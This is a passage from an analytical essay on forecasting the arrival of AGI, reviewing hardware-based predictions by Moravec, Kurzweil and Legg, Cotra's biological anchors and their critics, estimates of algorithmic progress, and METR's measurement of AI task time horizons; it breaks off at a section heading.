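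The 2023 hardware prediction was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, since $1,000 bought less than 10¹⁴ operations per second that year. With price-performance growing 40% a year, that is an error of nearly 14 years. Despite this error, Kurzweil's 2029 date for the Turing test now looks about right or even late, because companies spent billions of dollars on data centres instead of waiting for $1,000 computers to become powerful enough. Kurzweil's calculation was for a single machine and did not include that spending.

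Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, got a similar date from a different argument. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg traced these beliefs to reading an earlier book by Kurzweil in about 2001. Legg concluded that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. That would make algorithms that could exploit them increasingly valuable and give researchers a strong incentive to find some. In the 2020s, researchers would then be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which Legg expected would eventually lead to AGI.

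Much of this happened, as researchers found algorithms that keep improving with more data and compute. Legg had given a reason to expect such algorithms, whereas Moravec mostly assumed that software would follow hardware. But Legg's forecast therefore depends on research as well as hardware, and on an economic incentive that links the two.

In the interview, Legg still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a later version of his forecast, which gives the same odds for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. What AI has done in mathematics in 2026 casts some doubt on whether the two will arrive in that order.

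If AGI arrives around 2028, that will be weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Legg took his premises from Kurzweil, so their two forecasts would not be independent successes. Moravec and Kurzweil also disagreed by a factor of a hundred about how much calculation a brain performs, and an arrival in the late 2020s would not show who was right. Checking each premise separately is more informative. Moravec's hardware forecast and Legg's claim about algorithms pass that check, but Kurzweil's hardware forecast fails.

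### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil based their thresholds on the compute needed to run a mind. Training a modern AI model takes far more compute than running it for a second. Moravec partly foresaw this in his 1998 paper, where he predicted that supercomputers would process large training sets and copy the results into many robots, but he didn't account for training compute in his date.

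Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, estimated training compute directly. It forecast transformative AI, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". This definition depends on AI's effect on the world, but Cotra's model treats the arrival of transformative AI as a matter of having enough compute.

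Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this formula for the anchors based on neural networks:

*Training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ*

Here *F* is the computation the model performs per second of thinking at human speed. *P* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *KPᵅ* is the number of examples the model must learn from, which rises with *P*. *H* is the effective horizon, the length of each example in seconds of thought.

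Cotra set *F* at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. To get *P*, she noted that neural networks typically did 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. She judged that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Dividing 10¹⁶ by the product of these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

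The effective horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It measures how much work a model must do before it is possible to tell whether a change in training has made it better or worse. A model that answers customer-service calls can learn mostly from predicting the next word. Training a model to plan a research programme might mean waiting months for each result, and Cotra thought transformative AI might need abilities that natural selection had shaped over generations lasting years. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible. A year is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the choice of horizon alone can change the estimate of training compute by a factor of more than ten million.

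The report combined six anchors, which Epoch AI has also set out in a guide:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP (2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much as a brain computes from birth to age 32, with an allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | About as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
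| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of hours to days | 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that every anchor is too low. Some of the medians are rougher than they appear in the table. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives 10²⁷ FLOP for the lifetime anchor and a range of 10³² to 10³⁷ for the neural network anchors, and published figures for evolution run from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁵. The lifetime anchor depends heavily on an adjustment. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ in total. The anchor is at least a thousand times higher to allow for engineers being less efficient than biology.

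Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount of calculation, assuming that calculation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached her ceiling of 1% of national output. Better algorithms would halve the calculation required every two to three and a half years, up to a total reduction of a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and a thousandfold for the genome anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

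### Which inputs failed

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, and by early 2026 many forecasters expected AGI sooner than that. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander looks for the error. He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and calculation per dollar were close, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Physical compute grew somewhat faster than she expected because training runs also got longer, which she had left out. Her biggest error was assuming that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, when the rate was 200% according to later data. Overall, her model implied that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times.

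On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the difference and physical compute for the rest. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on the algorithmic component. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate in her forecast because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark, whereas nobody could yet aim directly at transformative AI. That adjustment produced about a third of her error in algorithmic growth. The rest came from the study itself. Astral Codex Ten explains that AlexNet's task had become easy, and that later research found much faster improvement on hard tasks.

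If effective compute started at GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grew at a constant 3.6 times a year, it would reach the short-horizon median after about 14 years, the medium after 19 and the long after 26. At 10.7 times a year, it would reach them after 7, 10 and 14 years. Cotra's actual median was later than 2039, the medium-horizon date at the slower rate, because her model assumes that growth slows as spending approaches its ceiling and algorithms run out of possible gains. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030 as the date of AGI.

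Alexander considers this a good result for forecasting, because correcting one input brings the model very close to current expectations. He also found that the strange anchors hardly affected the date, since the high and low ones roughly cancel. A model that keeps only the brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same date.

However, the retrospective tests how fast effective compute grew and gives little evidence about how much of it AGI needs. The corrected date agrees with what forecasters now believe, but that doesn't confirm it, because many of them reason from the same compute trends. Only the lifetime anchor has had anything like a test. Growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, effective compute passed that anchor's median in 2024, and AI was not transformative then. At that rate, the short-horizon anchor could be tested the same way in about 2027. If effective compute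 passed 10³⁴ in the early 2030s without transformative AI, that would be evidence against the anchor with the largest weight as well.

Some critics found the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and noted how little evidence supported its forecast of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve. Cotra spread her uncertainty about the threshold over more than ten orders of magnitude but allowed for almost none in the growth rates, which turned out to be wrong. As a result, the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030.

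### Whether a brain can date an AI system

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, disputes the threshold itself. He says that the date of AGI depends on the compute available, what researchers know about building minds, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can graph the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third. Ignorance of either the second or the third is enough to make the forecast date unreliable.

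Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computation AGI needs cannot be estimated from the brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing them seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either uses it. He sees the same mistake in estimates that replace the brain's processing rate with evolution's total computation or a brain-sized neural network.

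Cotra's model does allow for advances in knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms halve the compute required every few years. Yudkowsky replies that this assumption fits the past badly. At that rate, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher using 2006 methods should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with 50 times its compute. But in 2006 researchers could barely train neural networks more than a few layers deep, and extra compute did not help much. In 2007, the leading team in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 separate models because nobody knew how to get the same benefit from one large model.

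This is a good objection to treating algorithmic progress as a smooth multiplier over long periods. It is weaker against forecasts made within the deep learning era, when developers have had methods that keep improving with compute. Alexander writes that as of early 2026 no change on the scale Yudkowsky had in mind had occurred. The closest was the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they use more compute to answer. Yudkowsky had also suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop producing gains not far beyond GPT-3. Later models went much further, although they also relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

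Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the report. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* says that most of the criticism concerns assumptions that the report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* gives the report the more modest purpose of setting a rough upper limit on the date. If developers could build transformative AI by an expensive method, the limit is the date when they can afford that method, because they may find a cheaper one first.

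In Yudkowsky's essay, which is written as a dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy makes a version of this reply. The character argues that either the expensive method would work, in which case the report does provide an upper limit, or it might not, in which case Yudkowsky has no grounds for calling the report's date predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. He thinks the report's method is very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, and he expects AGI before the report's date for other reasons. So far, events have favoured the second claim.

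The upper limit holds only if the method works. A brain-sized network trained on enough examples might still lack something important. Repeating evolution is more likely to work, since evolution did produce intelligence, but the evolution anchor counts only the computation done by nervous systems. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which animals evolved.

Defenders of the anchors can also say that compute deserves its central place because it has changed more than any other input to AI. The 20-watt comparison overlooks that more training compute makes a model measurably better, while more electricity helps only if it powers more calculation. But compute's lead is small. According to the figures in Astral Codex Ten, physical compute has grown 3.6 times a year and algorithms have improved 3 times a year, so algorithms have contributed almost half of the growth on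 a logarithmic scale. Even if compute had contributed all of it, that would be a reason to track compute but would not show that AI becomes general at the amount of compute estimated from the brain.

Yudkowsky also cites Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median fits this well, at 32 years after the report, but Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years away when *The Singularity Is Near* appeared, and Legg's average was 19 years away in 2009. The pattern is loose, and it cannot prove that a particular calculation is wrong.

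The faster effective compute grows, the less an error in the threshold changes the forecast date. While effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold error, the gap between the medium and long horizons, moves the date by about four years. If budgets stopped growing in 2030, chips improved 1.4 times a year and algorithmic progress slowed to the 1.7 times a year that Hernandez and Brown measured, effective compute would grow about 2.4 times a year. The same error would then move the date by more than a decade.

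## Algorithmic progress and whether it follows hardware

Effective compute multiplies spending (*S*), price-performance (*P*) and the gain from better algorithms (*A*), so their growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale:

*log g(E) = log g(S) + log g(P) + log g(A)*

Genewein and colleagues multiply their estimates of yearly growth in hardware and spending by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

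| Factor | Yearly growth | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.5 | 0.18 | 17% |
| Spending | 2.5 | 0.40 | 38% |
| Algorithms | 3 | 0.48 | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25 | 1.05 | 100% |

The figure for algorithms is the least certain. Genewein and colleagues chose the low end of published estimates, which range from threefold to sixfold improvement a year. At sixfold, algorithms would supply 58% of the growth. If algorithms improve threefold but spending grows 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for training costs, algorithms supply 40%. Cheaper chips supply less than a fifth in each case.

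A forecast based on chip prices alone therefore leaves out most of the growth, unless chips also drive spending and algorithmic progress. Spending depends on investors. Algorithmic progress may depend more directly on hardware, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. If it depends on hardware strongly enough, a forecast of compute would also predict algorithmic progress.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

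Researchers infer the efficiency of algorithms from the compute that different models needed to reach the same level of performance. If one model needed 10²³ FLOP and another matched it two years later with 10²², methods became ten times as efficient, a factor of about 3.2 per year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists measure productivity, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. This measure includes anything besides compute that raises scores, such as better training data and training on questions like those in the test.

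One way to measure algorithmic progress is to plot the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score and see how fast it falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Such trends are often based on only a few models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Projected over a year, that would be a gain by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

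Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for 2012 to 2023 and found that methods became about three times as efficient each year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) dropped that assumption, studied 809 models and found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 a year.

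Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson also attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute, which seems to leave algorithms with much less than 45%. The difference comes partly from their starting point. They compare GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, the top scorer among the early models in their data, and find that compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. But Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. At the usual fivefold growth a year, a 5,000-fold increase would take more than five years, but their data cover only two and a half, so they probably overstate compute's share of progress at the frontier.

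Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can train old and new methods side by side. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses records from a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The contest fixes the data and the approximate size of the model, and progress from 2019 to 2026 came to about 1.6 times a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combines the published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times a year, well short of the 44 times found by multiplying the two gains. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore exaggerate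 their combined effect.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress and got about 2.5x a year, with a plausible range of 1.5x to 7.5x.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, small models, fixed data | 1.6 | Gundlach |
| Methods and public data, small models | 1.6 | Patel and Han |
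| Four pooled estimates | 2.5 | Tadepalli |
| Pretraining of published language models | 3 | Ho and colleagues |
| All training, including post-training | 10 (best guess; 2 to 50) | Epoch AI |
| Least compute to match an earlier score | 16 to 60 | MIRI |

Much of the disagreement about algorithmic progress is over what to include. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models' gains on some science and mathematics tests were equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute, and studies that cover only pretraining miss these gains.

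Algorithmic progress can also look faster when it is measured on models that are catching up to a level of performance rather than on the first to reach it. A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance for 3% of its training compute. On a graph this looks like a thirtyfold gain, because the graph leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which had to come first. The fastest estimates are therefore better evidence of how soon others can copy an ability than of when anyone will first reach AGI.

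Forecasters can also count the same improvement twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that this figure includes work needed just to keep larger machines running well. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their theoretical speed that it uses drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They might call that a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms. But a forecaster who multiplies this gain by the growth in chips counts it twice, because the estimate of growth in chips already includes the assumption that the machines run as well as before. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, but this would be double counting even if he is wrong about Amodei's figure.

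### Gains that depend on scale

All these rates treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier that is the same for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by taking a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replacing its modern components with older ones. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested since the LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at a small scale. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain, while Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

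Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the two curves to the scale of 2023 training runs gives a gap of 352 times.

A change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and it too mattered more at scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Together, these factors multiply to roughly 3,400, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

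Gains of this kind can look like continuing progress when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose that the advantage of a new design over an old one grows with compute as

*f(C) = k × C^γ*

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the measured advantage grows by a factor of *g^γ*, even if the design never changes. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern transformer, scaled up 4.1 times a year, would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, which implies γ is about 0.35. The same series of models would have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, and so would show no progress relative to it. If compute grew only 1.5 times a year, the apparent improvement over the LSTM would fall to about 15% a year.

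Ho and colleagues had tested this possibility by allowing the benefit of scale to change over time in their statistical model, and the estimated change was close to zero. But compute rose over time in their historical data, which makes the effects of compute and time hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues have the better method, because an experiment can vary one and hold the other fixed. However, they had to use tiny models, training their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolating the results by about five powers of ten. A modest error in the slope would therefore change the figure of 352 considerably.

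*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts their finding and illustrates it with an extreme case, in which capability is

*min(A, T) × T*

where *T* is training compute. With *T* at 100 and *A* at 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling *A* doubles capability to 10,000, but doubling it again changes nothing until developers have more compute. A brilliant set of new algorithms would then have to wait for hardware.

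But the successful algorithms may also suit large machines because researchers expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would benefit from it. If growth stopped, they would have good reason to look for methods that do more with the machines they have. If so, the gains up to 2023 would be a poor guide to algorithmic progress during a compute slowdown.

Since 2023, better data may also have contributed to progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation. Patel and Han report small-scale results that support this explanation, but they doubt that careful data selection matters as much for large models. They also think better designs have been valuable mainly for making very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured by testing efficiency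 in small models.

### Whether compute produces better algorithms

Long before large language models, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a more general link between hardware and algorithms. In the Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson observes that the two seemed to improve at similar rates, even though a few large companies develop chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups improve algorithms by watching and copying each other. Solving one production-planning problem became 43 million times faster in about 15 years, with a factor of roughly 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. In chess and Go programs, hardware accounted for about half of the progress.

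Hanson's favoured explanation is that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but lack the computing power to explore them. Better hardware lets them try more ideas, and some work. He later added that researchers might already know better algorithms that are useless on small machines, which is closer to what Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Both explanations imply that algorithmic progress will slow when hardware progress does.

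The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates of algorithmic progress now differ by more than a factor of ten, and some will match the rate of hardware progress by chance. The histories of particular ideas are more persuasive. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Developers also find that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. Other ideas show their value only in large models. Training a model to reason at length would probably not have helped GPT-2, so an experimenter limited to models of that size could have wrongly discarded the idea.

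Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute drives all algorithmic progress. They forecast the time horizon, *Y*, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. They assume that it depends only on training compute, *C*, multiplied by the gain from algorithms, *A*:

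*Y = F(A × C)*

*F* can be any smooth function. For algorithms they use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

*dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × X^λ*

*X* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A positive β means that each further percentage improvement is harder to find, and λ measures how much it helps to add experimental compute. The equation does not include the number of researchers.

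Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms:

*a = k × X^λ ÷ A^β*

If *A* rises quickly, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows. If *A* rises slowly, progress speeds up. The rate settles when the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which means that β*a* = λ*x*, where *x* is the growth rate of experimental compute. Rearranging,

*a = (λ/β) × x*

Algorithms therefore grow in proportion to compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at recent rates of growth the adjustment takes only months.

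The time horizon grows at the combined rate of training compute, *c*, and algorithms, multiplied by ε, the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute:

*y = ε × (c + a)*

If developers keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, *c* and *x* both equal the growth rate of the total, *r*. Substituting gives

*y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × r*

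Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant as well. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use the same algorithms. The fit was good over about four powers of ten, with some levelling off at the top.

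They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On this path, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. If the standard is success 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls in the slow period. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive in 2030, but one due in 2034 would arrive in 2040.

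Whitfill and colleagues also tested other assumptions. Adding human researchers to the equation makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. If returns to compute diminish, as the levelling off suggests they might, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters a great deal if spending levels off. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, if budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, algorithms would improve by a factor of only 1.47 a year in the model without researchers. Effective compute would take almost nine years to grow a thousandfold, compared with less than five if algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless.

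But Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute drives algorithmic progress, so their forecast cannot be evidence that it does. Data from before 2025 are of little use for testing this assumption, because compute, research staff and the time horizon all grew steadily together. A period when compute growth changed sharply would be a better test.

Recent data give some reason to doubt strict proportionality. Tadepalli reports that the time horizon doubled every 131 days after 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Epoch AI also observed that models improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to square with proportionality. Neither finding is decisive, because OpenAI was spending much more on research compute in 2025 even though its largest training run got smaller. The model would also fail if AI systems began to supply large amounts of research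 labour, which Whitfill and colleagues assume will not happen.

Even if compute drives algorithmic progress, chip prices alone are not enough to forecast AGI. Price-performance grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and spending by a factor of 2.5, so cheaper chips account for 31% of the growth in physical compute. If algorithms follow compute, cheaper chips also account for 31% of algorithmic progress, and spending accounts for the rest. Even on the strongest case for hardware, then, AGI's date depends mainly on spending.

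### Discoveries that nobody can describe in advance

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that nobody could forecast discoveries scientifically, and he used this to argue against the idea that history follows predictable laws. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history, and no scientific method can predict the growth of knowledge, so none can predict the course of history. Popper thought the growth of knowledge was unpredictable because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". An essay at Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already know it, so it would not be future knowledge. A forecaster in 2012 who could have described the transformer in enough detail to predict it would have invented it.

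Popper's argument undermines a forecast of AGI only if AGI requires something that nobody yet knows. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish steady work from insight. Steady work takes time and effort, but people already know how to approach the problem, so past progress is some guide to how long the rest will take. An insight may come next month or in fifty years. They thought there were strong theoretical reasons to expect predictions of when AI will arrive to be poor, and they found that experts contradicted one another in a collection of 95 such predictions.

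Algorithmic progress has included both steady work and insights. The data improvements that Patel and Han measured look like steady work, because researchers can filter a dataset in a new way, train a model on it and see whether it does better. The transformer looks more like an insight. Genewein and colleagues say that efficiency has improved mainly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, while Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer alone with 72% of the gains they could account for. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues left out most data improvements and everything after 2023, where many of the small changes would be.

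Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but forecasters can reply that they only need to know how fast discoveries improve performance. An insurer can predict the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts similarly didn't describe any future invention. If Popper's argument ruled out forecasts of this kind, it would also rule out forecasts of chip prices, which have been fairly accurate.

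Insurers can predict the number of fires in a year because there are many of them. Similarly, if small discoveries arrive independently at an average of 100 a decade, the number in any one decade will usually be between 80 and 120. But if breakthroughs as important as the transformer arrive independently at an average of one a decade, there is a 37% chance of none in the next ten years. An average calculated from one or two past breakthroughs is also very uncertain. The more that past algorithmic progress depended on a few breakthroughs, the less useful its rate is for forecasting.

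A steady rate of progress can also depend on conditions that change. Popper distinguished immutable laws from contingent trends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. If algorithms have improved smoothly because compute grew smoothly, as Hanson's explanation implies, their past improvement gives no independent reason to expect progress after growth in compute slows.

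The most serious difficulty is that researchers measure algorithmic progress on abilities that AI already has. They can calculate how much less compute a model needs to match an earlier one, but they cannot do this for an ability that no model has reached. A threefold gain each year in matching old models is as compatible with AGI needing several new insights as with it needing none, in which case more compute and steady work would be enough. If AGI needed two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each took ten years on average, the 90% range for the total wait would be about 4 to 47 years. That calculation assumes we know the number of breakthroughs and their average rate, but nobody knows either.

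## Extrapolating measured abilities

A forecaster can avoid guessing how much compute AGI needs by plotting what AI systems can do against the date and extending the line. Ability reflects everything that goes into a system, including chips, budgets, data and methods, so one line can replace several forecasts. But the forecaster needs a measure of ability that keeps its meaning as models become hundreds of times better, and must also decide what value would count as AGI.

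### Scaling laws

The most regular measure of a language model is its loss, the average error it makes in predicting text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute:

*L(C) = (C₀/C)^α*

Here *C* is compute, *C₀* is a constant, and α was about 0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so each tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 11%. Later versions of the formula add a constant, because no model can predict text perfectly. Developers rely on these laws to plan large training runs. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

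A developer cannot work out from a model's predicted loss alone which tasks the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a model can lower it by getting better at common phrases or at the difficult steps of a proof. Success at a task can also change much more abruptly than the error rate at each step. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model must get every one right. With a 5% chance of error at each step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. At 1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.1% about 90%. Someone who knew the number of steps could have predicted that rise, but for most real work nobody knows how many steps there are, which errors would make the task fail, or how many of them the model would notice and fix.

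### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures their success at tasks directly and expresses it in terms of how long the tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The examples below show the range.

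| Time a skilled person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data files, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a GPU, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up |

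To get the human times, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

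Models succeed less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80%. It was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Taking a ratio of five gives a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 36% of the time on tasks of 32 hours.

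A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's reliability varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

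METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. If the logistic curve were extended that far, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about five minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers another curve, based on a constant chance of failure in each minute of a task, which would give about 14 minutes. On either curve, the model would be far from reliable on tasks that take a person two working days.

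### How fast the horizon has grown

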